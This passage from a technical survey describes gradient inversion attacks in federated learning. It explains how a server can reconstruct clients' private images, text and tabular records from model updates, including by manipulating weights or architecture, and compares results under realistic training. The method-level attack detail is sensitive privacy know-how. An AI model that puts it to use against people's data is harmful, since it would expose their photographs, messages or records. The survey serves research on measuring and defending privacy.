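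An attacker without suitable photographs may be able to train the generator on the gradients themselves. Jeon and colleagues did this with gradients from 200 clients over four rounds, and the generator gradually learned to generate faces at 32 × 32 pixels. Attacks worked better with this generator than with one trained on the wrong kind of image. Unlike the generator of Hitaj and colleagues, this one is used to recover the particular images behind each gradient.

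GIAS adjusts a separate copy of the generator for every image, which takes a lot of memory. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches its intermediate layers instead. After finding a latent code, the attack adjusts the output of one layer after another, moving towards the final image. It limits how far each output may change, because larger changes could produce unrealistic images, and keeps the version whose gradient matches best.

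They compared five attacks on an untrained 18-layer ResNet, with no batch statistics and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The last two columns come from a separate test with larger batches. All the figures are average PSNR:

| Method | ImageNet, one image | Faces, one image | ImageNet, batch of 4 | ImageNet, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.08 | 15.35 | 14.37 | 12.08 |
| GradInversion | 16.51 | 14.95 | 14.09 | 11.88 |
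| GGL, latent code only | 13.39 | 15.13 | 13.19 | 11.09 |
| GIAS | 17.49 | 20.18 | 15.59 | 13.61 |
| GIFD | 20.05 | 21.34 | 16.43 | 13.81 |

Generators help most with faces, which vary less than ImageNet's photographs and are easier to learn. Without batch statistics, GradInversion was no better than the method it was designed to improve. At a batch size of 32, no method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels.

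GGL does worst on ImageNet because it can return only images that its generator can produce. However, when Fang and colleagues added strong noise to the gradients of face images, GGL had the highest PSNR of the five, at 14.90 against 13.71 for GIFD. Its faces were still well formed but quite different from the originals. A latent-only search recovers the meaning of an image but not the image itself, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. A convincing face is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless someone compares it with the client's photograph.

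A generator can also make reconstructions worse if its training images differ from the client's. Fang and colleagues tried to reconstruct paintings of guitars, elephants and horses using a generator trained on ImageNet. GIAS scored 17.28 decibels, while a plain pixel search scored 18.35. GIFD still scored 19.33, because its search can move further from what the generator learned.

### Diffusion models

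More recent attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images through many small denoising steps. The gradient-guided diffusion attack in *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) uses the client's gradient to steer these steps. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) applies a diffusion model to large batches, but only to generate images representative of the user. These are closer to the class representatives of the early GAN attacks than to reconstructions.

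In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to clean up the output of existing attacks. The attacker computes updates from public images and runs the chosen attack on them, which gives noisy reconstructions whose originals it knows. It trains a denoiser on these pairs to remove the specific kind of noise that the attack leaves, then applies the denoiser during the real attack. Perceptual similarity rose by up to 46 per cent, and the tests included updates from 256 photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. However, a denoiser can add plausible detail that was never in the photograph. The attacker needs public images similar to the client's, but generator-based attacks already needed those.

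### Vision transformers with low-rank adapters

Many image models are now vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them through attention layers. A positional embedding, a list of numbers added to each patch, records where the patch belongs. The GradInversion approach also works on these models, and the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that they are considerably more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

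Clients rarely train such large models in full. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they download a pretrained model, freeze its weights and train only small additions to them. At rank 16, the addition to a 384 × 384 weight matrix is the product of a 384 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 384 matrix. The client then sends gradients for 12,288 parameters instead of 147,456, so an attacker has far less to match. When Guo and colleagues attacked models trained with small sets of parameters like these, they could reconstruct low-resolution images but not ImageNet photographs.

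In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found another obstacle in the positional embeddings, which are normally frozen as well, so the client sends no gradients for them. Without those gradients, a jumbled image produced nearly the same gradient as the real one, and GIAS often returned the right patches in the wrong places. To remove the ambiguity, they had the server add trainable positional embeddings to every block of the transformer. The gradients of these embeddings show where the content belongs, and GIAS matches them along with the adapter gradients.

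| Images, one at a time | GIAS | GIAS with positional gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| Cars, 64 × 64 | 9.04 | 20.78 |
| Celebrity faces, 128 × 128 | 11.71 | 19.54 |

These PSNR figures show that even a small update isn't private if it contains the right information. Lowering the rank didn't restore privacy either, since the positional gradients still added 10.67 decibels on CIFAR-10 at rank 16. But the largest images were only 128 × 128 pixels, so the results don't contradict the failure of Guo and colleagues on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test also covered only ten clients.

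Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious because it defines the model openly before training and doesn't tamper with the weights. They add that the extra embeddings improve the model and increase its computation by only 0.016 per cent, so clients would have reason to accept them. By the stricter standard of Geiping and colleagues, this server is malicious because it changes the architecture, even if the change is easy to justify. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an explicitly malicious attack on LoRA, in which the server poisons the pretrained model and then calculates the data directly, without a generator or public images.

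Averaging still limits the positional attack. PSNR rose from 12.10 to 20.97 decibels with four images per batch, but the gains were much smaller with 16 or 32. When clients trained on 16 images over two to eight local steps, GIAS improved from about 11 decibels to between 13.1 and 13.6. GradViT, an attack on vision transformers that uses no generator, reached about 14 decibels without the extra embeddings, although its images were less similar to the originals by LPIPS. Clipping the gradients made little difference, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost entirely prevented reconstruction but also lowered the model's accuracy.

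## Exact recovery in deeper networks and from larger batches

Dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives an exact copy of the input, but only at a fully connected layer and generally only for one record. Gradient matching can handle convolutions and batches, but the images it produces are approximate and sometimes wrong. Later attacks extended exact calculation to convolutional layers and then to batches.

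### Working back through convolutions

Zhu and Blaschko's R-GAP attack starts at the last layer of a network and calculates the input of each layer in turn until it reaches the image. The proof by Geiping and colleagues works backwards in the same way, but only through fully connected layers, and one of them must have a bias. R-GAP needs no bias and can pass through convolutions. It was derived for a binary classifier and the gradient of a single image.

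The attack uses a property of networks with ReLU. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let μ be the model's output multiplied by $y$, so that a positive μ means a correct prediction. The loss is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-\mu})$. If the attacker multiplies each weight in a layer by its gradient and adds up the products, the total is the same for every layer:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \mu\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{-\mu}{1+e^{\mu}}$$

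The attacker knows the weights and gradients and can therefore solve for μ, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's output. Dividing the last layer's weight gradients by this derivative gives that layer's input.

The equation can have two solutions. For example, a total of −0.269 fits both μ = 1 and μ = 1.6. These values correspond to two versions of the same image, one 1.6 times as bright as the other, and both versions produce identical gradients at every layer. Zhu and Blaschko call the false version twin data. Twin data are also a problem for gradient matching, because both images have zero distance to the observed gradient. When Zhu and Blaschko started a gradient-matching search close to the twin, it converged to the twin.

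At each earlier layer, the previous step gives the attacker the layer's output, which is the next layer's input with the activation function undone, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Each output value and each weight's gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's input values with known coefficients, so both provide linear equations for the input.

A filter with the weights (1, 2) that slides over the input (1, 0, 2, 1) has the outputs 1, 4 and 4. These three outputs don't determine the four input values, since the input (−1, 1, 1.5, 1.25) has the same outputs. If the derivatives of the loss with respect to the three outputs are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the gradient of the filter's first weight is 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7. The second input would give 0.15, so the gradient rules it out.

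In general, the attacker solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_i \\ K_i \end{pmatrix} x_i = \begin{pmatrix} z_i \\ \nabla W_i \end{pmatrix}$$

where $x_i$ is the input of layer $i$, $z_i$ its output before the activation function, $W_i$ its weights written as one large matrix and $K_i$ a matrix built from the derivatives.

### When the equations run out

If the same filter moves two positions at a time over six input values, its three outputs and two weights give five equations for six unknowns, so the attacker can't calculate the input from this layer alone. With ReLU, each zero output removes another equation, because it shows only that the weighted sum was not positive.

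Other layers can sometimes make up the shortage. If an earlier layer has more outputs than inputs, its outputs can't take arbitrary values, which restricts the possible inputs of the layers after it. For each layer, Zhu and Blaschko subtract the number of outputs, weights and such restrictions from the number of input values. If the result is positive at any layer, complete recovery is impossible.

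They checked this index by running gradient matching on five small networks with CIFAR-10 images:

| Highest index of any layer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| −484 | 0.000000004 |
| −208 | 0.0003 |
| 316 | 0.013 |
| 405 | 0.056 |
| 405 | 0.063 |

Extra parameters in later layers did not help the attacker when a layer close to the image had too few equations. The index can also guide a defence. Zhu and Blaschko removed one skip connection, a shortcut that carries a block's input past the block, from an 18-layer ResNet. They chose a block where the removal raised the index sharply. The error of Geiping and colleagues' attack nearly tripled, and the network classified images slightly better. Removing a skip connection from a less critical block made little difference to the attack.

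R-GAP uses only the equations of the layer it is solving, so it fails on some networks that gradient matching can still attack. These are the mean squared errors on networks with random weights:

| Network | Gradient matching | R-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| CNN6, enough equations at every layer | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| CNN6 with a narrower second layer | 0.053 | 1.4 |
| LeNet with sigmoid | 0.00000004 | 0.0001 |
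| LeNet with leaky ReLU | 0.052 | 0.0000000002 |

The leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of each negative value through, so the attacker can undo it exactly. With the sigmoid, errors at one layer grow more on the way back to the image, and gradient matching was more accurate than R-GAP. R-GAP was faster by orders of magnitude. Zhu and Blaschko compared it with the original search by squared distance, but not with the cosine search that Geiping and colleagues had designed for networks with ReLU. They left open how to extend R-GAP to a batch.

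### The limit of isolating records

A neuron followed by a ReLU fires for a record if its output before the ReLU is positive, and only the records it fires for contribute to its gradient. If a neuron fires for just one record in a batch, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient still recovers the layer's input for that record.

A neuron's weights and bias define a flat boundary through the space of possible records, and the neuron fires for every record on one side. It can therefore isolate a record only if a flat boundary can separate that record from the rest of the batch. If the records have a single feature, such as age, a neuron can isolate only the youngest and the oldest person. With more features, the record must be a corner of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every record. Images have thousands of features, so many images in a batch are corners,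 but most records in a large tabular batch with few features lie inside the hull.

### Separating mixtures

*SPEAR* (2024) can recover a whole batch exactly even if no neuron isolates a record. Suppose the batch is A, B and C. Two neurons that don't fire for C might have the gradients 2A − B and A + 3B, which lie in the plane through A, B and the origin. Two neurons that don't fire for B give the plane through A, C and the origin. The planes meet in a line that contains only multiples of A, and the bias gradients show which multiple is the record.

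The attacker has to guess which neurons fire for which records. At the start of training, about half the neurons don't fire for a given record, so about half of all the gradients lie in the plane of A and B. A plane through two randomly chosen gradients contains few others unless both neurons fail to fire for the same record. The attacker can therefore check a guess by counting the gradients in the plane.

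For a batch of $b$ records, the gradient of the layer's weights is

$$G = D\,X^{\top}$$

where each column of $X$ is a record and $D$ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each neuron's output for each record. The rank of $G$, the number of independent directions among its rows, is at most $b$ and normally equals it, so the server can read off the batch size. A standard decomposition splits $G$ into two matrices, $G = LR$, that are related to the true ones by an unknown matrix $Q$ with $b$ rows and $b$ columns:

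$$D = L\,Q, \qquad X^{\top} = Q^{-1}R$$

For 20 CIFAR-10 images, the attacker has to find the 400 entries of $Q$ instead of 61,440 pixel values. Each guess picks $b-1$ neurons. If none of them fires for a particular record, they determine one column of $Q$ up to scale. The attacker keeps columns that give many zeros in $D$, assembles $Q$, and checks whether the reconstructed records would make exactly the right neurons fire.

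About $b/2^{b-1}$ of the guesses are useful, which is three in four for three records but only one in 26,000 for twenty. The expected number of guesses therefore grows exponentially with batch size, and a batch of 16 takes about 180,000. A graphics card can test many guesses at once. With 20 images per batch, *SPEAR* recovered 99 of 100 batches on each dataset, including ImageNet photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. On ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, its reconstructions had a PSNR of 124 decibels, so only rounding errors remained. Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 19.6 decibels in 18 minutes, although it received the labels and *SPEAR* did not.

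A wider layer makes the search easier. With 24 images and 200 neurons, the attack recovered 63 per cent of batches before reaching its limit of two billion guesses, and with 2,000 neurons it recovered them all. Gradient matching can also improve the guesses, because even a rough reconstruction shows which neurons probably don't fire for each image. The combined attack recovered all ten test batches of 50 images and six of ten batches of 100. *No More Guessing* reports that a faster successor, SPEAR++, can recover batches of up to 200.

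*SPEAR* assumes a fully connected layer with ReLU and a batch smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of input values. It doesn't require random weights, and on an MNIST network with batches of ten, it generally needed fewer guesses after training than before, though it did slightly worse at one stage. It also works when clients take several local steps, because a record tends to activate the same neurons from one step to the next. When clients trained on 20 images for 50 steps, it recovered 90 of 100 updates. Noise about as large as a typical gradient entry lowered its PSNR to about 29 decibels, as good as Geiping and colleagues' attack achieved without noise.

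In a convolutional network, exact recovery again gives only the input to the first fully connected layer. The researchers recovered these features almost perfectly from VGG16, a large image classifier, for batches of 16 photographs, and then searched for images that would produce them. The resulting images were still approximate, but they were closer to the originals than those from gradient matching alone, with an LPIPS of 0.36 against 0.56.

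Activation functions that rarely output zero remove the information *SPEAR* needs to find $Q$, but the gradient still has a low rank. Bouros and Liavas use the low rank to narrow a gradient-matching search. Their attack can search only mixtures of the directions in the first layer's gradient instead of adjusting every pixel, which reduces the unknowns for eight CIFAR-10 images from 24,576 to 64. They also penalise images whose inner features are not mixtures of the directions in later layers' gradients. The reconstructions improved considerably in some settings but were not exact.

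### Exact text from transformers

Text suits this approach because the attacker can test every token in a language model's limited vocabulary. Each attention layer in a transformer multiplies the vectors that represent the tokens by a weight matrix called the query matrix. The gradient of this matrix consists of weighted sums of those vectors, as in any fully connected layer. *DAGER* (2024) uses this property to check whether a token was in the batch.

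Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "doctor", (0, 1, 1) for "late" and (1, 1, 0) for "rude". If a client trains on "doctor late", every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the first two vectors, so its first two numbers add up to the third. This is also true of the vectors for "doctor" and "late", but not of the vector for "rude". The attacker doesn't need the gradient of the embedding table, so freezing the table would not prevent the attack.

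In GPT-2, a token's vector also depends on its position, so the attacker tests every token at every position. For a batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the test reduced a vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible first tokens. The attacker then uses the gradient of the second attention layer to remove the remaining errors and find the order of the tokens. In GPT-2, the vector that enters this layer at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker extends each candidate sentence one token at a time, runs it through the first part of the model and keeps the versions that pass the same test on the second layer's gradient.

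These are the shares of words recovered (ROUGE-1) from batches of film reviews:

| Model | Numbers per token vector | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100% | 98.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 99.7% |

The test fails when the number of tokens approaches the length of the vectors, because combinations of the gradient's columns can then produce any vector and every word passes. Larger models use longer vectors, so they leak larger batches. On GPT-2, *DAGER* recovered all the words from eight reviews, while LAMP, an earlier attack that searches by gradient matching, recovered 6.8 per cent.

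BERT is harder to attack because every position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can't build sentences one token at a time. From BERT's gradients, the attack recovered single sentences perfectly but only 37 per cent of the words from eight film reviews. With GPT-2 under FedAvg, it recovered 95 per cent of the words after a client had trained on 16 reviews for ten epochs in batches of four. It also recovered 94 to 95 per cent of the words when clients trained LLaMa-2 with low-rank adapters of rank 256. The researchers left defences such as differential privacy to later work.

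### Subtracting recovered records

An attacker who isolates one record can use it to isolate others. Suppose one neuron fires only for A, a second for A and B, and a third for B and C. The attacker recovers A from the first neuron by division, then computes A's contribution to the second neuron's gradient and subtracts it, leaving only B's contribution. Subtracting B's contribution from the third neuron's gradient then leaves only C's.

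*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, takes this procedure from erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message when some packets are lost. Each packet combines one or more pieces of the message. A packet with only one piece reveals it, and removing that piece from the other packets can leave more of them with only one. As the attack removes the outer records, records from the interior of the batch become corners that it can isolate too, so the convex-hull limit no longer applies.

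To subtract a record's gradient, the attacker must know the record's label, because the gradient depends on it. The attacker runs the recovered record through the model and looks for a label that would produce the observed bias gradient. A match confirms that the record is genuine. If no label fits, the candidate is a mixture of records and the attacker discards it. This check does not require access to the client's data.

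The chain needs a few isolated records to begin. If every neuron fired independently for each of 100 records with probability one half, the chance that a given neuron fired for exactly one record would be about 1 in $10^{28}$. In practice, some neurons fire for almost every image and others only for unusual ones, such as very dark photographs, so the unusual images leak first. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stopped at a total of 61.

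For a passive server, which only observes the gradients, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* reports these average shares of recovered records:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
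| Smartphone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The method recovers 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images, far more than the 21.8 per cent that isolation alone recovered from 100 photographs in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. But it does much worse on some simpler data, and it breaks down between 128 and 256 records on every dataset where it had worked well.

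The attack requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer and ReLU, though later layers can be of any kind. Image classifiers rarely begin this way. The attack also needs the cross-entropy loss and the gradient of a single FedSGD step, and the paper leaves FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work. All the tests used a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons. The passive tests used random initial weights, although the abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", so they show only what a server could recover in the first round. The tests also used 64-bit arithmetic. Training normally uses lower precision, and the larger rounding errors could matter when an attack subtracts one record after another.

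### A server that separates the records itself

A malicious server can choose the first layer's weights and biases so that each neuron fires for only a few records. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* introduced trap weights, which make most of the neurons' outputs negative. Other attacks insert a fully connected layer whose biases act as cut-offs, so that neighbouring neurons differ by about one record. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, point out that clients may notice the added layer, and that the layer works best when it has about four times as many neurons as there are records. Their attack uses a fully connected layer already in the network, recovers that layer's input and then looks for the image with the simplest mathematical description that fits it. When the server in the peeling attack set the first layer's biases using a batch of similar images, the share of CIFAR-10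 images recovered from a batch of 256 rose from 21.5 to 99.9 per cent.

### Checking tabular records

People can often see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but a false row of ages and incomes can look as plausible as a real one. *No More Guessing*, from April 2026, describes an attack that lets a malicious server prove which reconstructed rows are genuine. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so the neurons' boundaries are parallel and cut the client's dataset into slices. The server also sets the later layers so that each neuron has a known, constant effect on the output. After rescaling, the difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients is a weighted sum of only the records in the slice between them.

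In each round, the server cuts the slices more finely and redraws the last layer's weights, which changes the weighting of the records. Suppose a slice gave 2A + 3B and the server cuts it in two. If the cut separates A from B, the new slices might give 5A and 4B, which can be combined to give 2A + 3B. If both records are still in one slice, it might give 5A + 4B, and no multiple of this equals 2A + 3B. The server can therefore tell whether to cut again. The proof assumes that no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others.

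With 1,000 neurons, the server recovered all 2,048 of a client's California census records within 11 rounds and could verify them all after the twelfth. It also recovered the incomes the model was learning to predict, by calculating which value would produce the observed gradient. An earlier attack with parallel boundaries needed 20 rounds, even when given the ideal setting for its smallest slice. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 genuine records and about 430 false ones, which the attacker couldn't tell apart.

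These results assume that the client computes one gradient over the same complete dataset in every round. A hospital might take part that often, but a phone may join only once. The researchers also tested FedAvg with 1,024 records and 30 rounds of attack. When the client trained for two epochs per round in batches of 512, the server recovered about 863 records and accepted 116 false ones. With five epochs in batches of 128, it recovered about 259 and accepted 27 false ones. Local training shifts the boundaries between steps, so passing the check no longer proves that a recovered record is correct.

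## How much the attacks recover under realistic training conditions

Most reconstruction attacks start from a gradient that a client computed in one step on a small batch, often with an untrained model. A working federated system rarely gives the server such a gradient. Clients usually take many local steps, the model improves from round to round, and some systems compress or encrypt the updates. Several teams have tested attacks under these conditions since 2024, and they disagree about how much data leaks.

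Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested an honest-but-curious server that reconstructs images. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 107 publications from 2016 to 2025 and sorted them by eight sets of assumptions about the attacker. Both papers are labelled SoK, for "systematisation of knowledge", and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack, including some that need a malicious server. Zhu and colleagues ran nine attacks in simulated federated training for *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*.

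| | Du and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Pixel search, generator search, an attack on compressed gradients | Pixel search, three generator methods, two malicious-server attacks | Eight server attacks, one client attack |
| Batch size | 1 to 100 | 1 to 64 | 10 or 50 |
| Local training in the FedAvg tests | Up to 10 steps | 1 to 5 epochs | 1 to 5 epochs |
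| Evidence | Mainly LPIPS and PSNR | PSNR, LPIPS and pictures | Pictures |

### What several local steps hide

Under FedAvg, the server sees only the total change in the weights. The earlier model predicts $wx + b$, with $w = 1$, $b = 0$ and half the squared error as its loss. Suppose a client trains it on record A ($x = 2$, $y = 1$) and then on record B ($x = 1$, $y = 3$), with a learning rate of 0.1.

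The gradients for A are 2 and 1, so the weights become 0.8 and −0.1. At these new weights, the gradients for B are −2.3 and −2.3. The server divides the total change by −0.1 and gets −0.3 and −1.3. Now suppose it has already guessed both records correctly and wants to check them:

| What the server simulates | Result for $w$ | Result for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, as the client did | −0.3 | −1.3 |
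| Both records at the starting weights | 0 | −1 |
| B, then A | 1.2 | −0.4 |

The server can confirm a correct guess only by simulating the client's training exactly. To do this, it needs the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of records. It also has to assign the recovered labels to the right steps. In later epochs, the client usually shuffles its records into new batches, and the server doesn't know the new order.

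Du and colleagues derived the effect for a fully connected network from R-GAP's equation, which finds the model's output from the sum of the products of the last layer's weights and gradients. Each further local step adds another term to this sum, so the server finds the wrong output, and the error carries over into the reconstructed image. Sometimes the equation has no solution. One step can't give a sum below about −0.278, so if two steps contribute −0.269 each, no single image could produce their total of −0.538.

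They then measured the effect by letting a client train repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images. These are the LPIPS scores, where lower means a closer copy:

| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel search | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, generator search | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100, pixel search | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
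| CIFAR-100, generator search | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Du and colleagues treat any reconstruction with an LPIPS score above 0.1 as unrecognisable, and under that standard every attack failed by the fourth step. The trend is convincing, but the cut-off doesn't apply generally, because LPIPS depends on the size of the images and on the network that computes it. Yin and colleagues obtained recognisable ImageNet photographs with an average score of 0.484.

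### Does the server know the training settings?

The studies disagree about whether the server knows enough to simulate a client's training. Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions from level 0, where the attacker has only the gradient and model, to level 5, where the attacker tampers with the model. They put knowledge of the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs at level 3, as information a server typically lacks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, treat the same settings as part of the basic protocol. The second view fits ordinary FedAvg better because the server normally chooses these settings, although a client could deviate from them.

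Guo and colleagues tested three servers on CIFAR-100 with the attack by Geiping and colleagues. One knew the settings and simulated the client's training, one simulated it with the wrong settings, and one treated the update as a single gradient. The figures are PSNR in decibels:

| Local epochs | Local batch size | Settings known | Settings wrong | Treated as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14.11 | 11.75 | 11.53 |
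| 2 | 16 | 15.17 | 13.67 | 11.62 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.51 | 10.93 | 11.48 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.58 | 11.63 | 10.48 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.85 | 12.22 | 11.03 |

A server that knew the settings usually gained one to three decibels, but even then it stayed below the 16-decibel threshold for a leak. The advantage disappeared when clients trained on one image at a time, which requires the most steps. In Du and colleagues' version of the test, knowing the batch size made almost no difference. After ten batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the pixel search scored 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it.

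Zhu and colleagues used longer local training. With 100 clients, each client trained on about 400 CIFAR images in batches of 10, or 40 steps per epoch. The attack by Geiping and colleagues returned a few vaguely recognisable pictures, and the original attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* returned disordered ones. With ten clients, and therefore about 400 steps, even the attack by Geiping and colleagues produced only blocks of colour.

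However, in one test by Zhu and colleagues, with 1,000 clients each holding about 50 images, the attack by Geng and colleagues recovered clear pictures from a small fully connected network after two local epochs. The learning rate was only 0.004, so the weights hardly moved and the update resembled a single gradient. Geiping and colleagues had also found that many steps at a low learning rate gave little protection. A phone with a few dozen photographs is therefore more exposed than a hospital with thousands, if the model and learning rate also make the attack easier. Zhu and colleagues point out that few developers would choose that network, which reached only 51 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86 per cent for an 18-layer ResNet.

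### Is the information missing, or is the search too weak?

A failed search doesn't prove that the update is safe. Fan and colleagues argue that gradient matching often fails because the optimiser never reaches a match. When they ran an early attack on single images and a small ReLU network, the search stopped at a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the client's gradient, and the recovered images had a PSNR of only 10 to 11 decibels. Earlier researchers had read such results as evidence that many noisy images share one gradient. But when Fan and colleagues added visible noise to the real image, its gradient moved by less than 0.1, so the recovered image was a poor match rather than another image with the same gradient.

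Fan and colleagues' attack, FedLeak, compares only a selected part of the gradient and penalises dummy images that produce large gradients. The server receives neither batch statistics nor data resembling the client's. The researchers chose the test conditions from published federated systems and industrial software libraries, and report high-fidelity reconstructions under those conditions.

Du and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about practical risk, but their results independently support matching only part of the gradient. When they attacked GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, using only the gradient of one early block with 2.27 per cent of the parameters, the LPIPS score was 0.088, against 0.205 with the whole gradient. The smaller target was easier to match, so their failures with whole gradients may understate what a better search could recover.

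Fan and colleagues argue that two images are unlikely to share a gradient because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels. This holds for one image, but different batches can average to the same gradient, as the earlier one-input example showed. Du and colleagues also prove, by a linear approximation, that a false batch with a matching gradient exists when the batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, because there are then fewer equations than unknowns. An 18-layer ResNet for ImageNet has about 11.7 million parameters, and 78 color photographs of 224 × 224 pixels have more values than that. In Du and colleagues' experiments, searches failed well before this point.

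### Batch size, resolution and repeated labels

Du and colleagues attacked single gradients from an untrained 18-layer ResNet, with batches of up to 100 and images of up to 512 × 512 pixels. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and poorly beyond those limits. Generator searches worked better than the other attacks on large inputs.

Guo and colleagues' bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. Moving from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies that square root by 7, and moving from one image to 64 multiplies it by 8. The proof assumes that the search has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't the case for deep networks, so the bound indicates the trend but isn't a guarantee for clients.

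Averages over a batch also hide the images at greatest risk. Du and colleagues defended the use of averages on the ground that images in a batch usually come out about equally well. They then counted an image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 decibels and its LPIPS below 0.1:

| CIFAR-10 batch size | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search: share of images leaked | 67% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
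| Pixel search: chance that the most exposed image leaked | 95% | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Generator search: share of images leaked | 48.3% | 5.1% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Generator search: chance that the most exposed image leaked | 82.5% | 55% | 7.5% | 8.75% |

At a batch size of 20, about one image in 20 leaked, but the most exposed image had roughly a 50 per cent chance of leaking. At a batch size of 100, the generator search still recovered one image in almost 9 per cent of cases. The risk to a client is low but not zero, which agrees with Geiping and colleagues' finding that a few images can remain recoverable in a large batch.

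Images are harder to reconstruct when they share a label with others in the batch. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images and increased the number that shared a label. The PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 22.0 decibels with four different labels to 14.0 when all four were the same. The gradient of one image became almost parallel to that of the whole batch, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, which left little information for separating the images. The photographs of a client who captures only one subject are therefore better protected, although the labels remain easy to recover.

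Reconstructions often lose details before they lose the subject. When Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks, they recovered the outlines but not the time on the dial. Their reconstructions also lost numbers and lettering in other photographs. Losing the text would remove most of the private content from a photograph of a document, but the outline of a face or a medical scan may already be sensitive.

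### How far training has progressed

Du and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked each model in every round. The PSNR of the reconstructions was highest in the early rounds. On the 11-layer VGG-11, it stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. They attribute the decline to the gradient changing more abruptly in a trained network when the image changes slightly, which causes the attack's search for the image to get stuck.

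Guo and colleagues also recovered less from trained models, but they suggest a different reason, that different images produce more similar gradients once the model has learned its classes. Both mechanisms could operate together. But neither study shows that a trained model is safe in general. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from trained networks, and Yin and colleagues did so from batches when they had the exact batch statistics. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), on federated learning between hospitals, describes an attack that can work even when those statistics change from batch to batch, as they do in ordinary local training.

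The evidence on network design is less consistent. Guo and colleagues recovered a single image from a 50-layer ResNet less well than a batch of 64 images from an 18-layer one. Yin and colleagues, using batch statistics and features from self-supervised training, had found the 50-layer network easier to attack. Du and colleagues found that removing any one skip connection from a ResNet made the attack much less effective, especially if the connection was near the input. Developers can't simply remove all skip connections, because they also make deep networks easier to train.

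### Pictures that owe little to the gradient

Generator attacks can appear to succeed under realistic conditions even when they recover little from the gradient. Guo and colleagues tested GGL, which searches only the input of a pretrained generator, and replaced the client's gradient with random noise. With the correct label, GGL still produced convincing images of the right kind of object, because the label and the generator's training supplied nearly all the information in them.

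Zhu and colleagues also observed this effect. GGL's pictures became clearer when clients held more data and trained for more epochs, which should have made the attack harder. The attack failed with an untrained generator. GGL's pictures still reveal something if the label is private, but they don't reveal the client's photograph.

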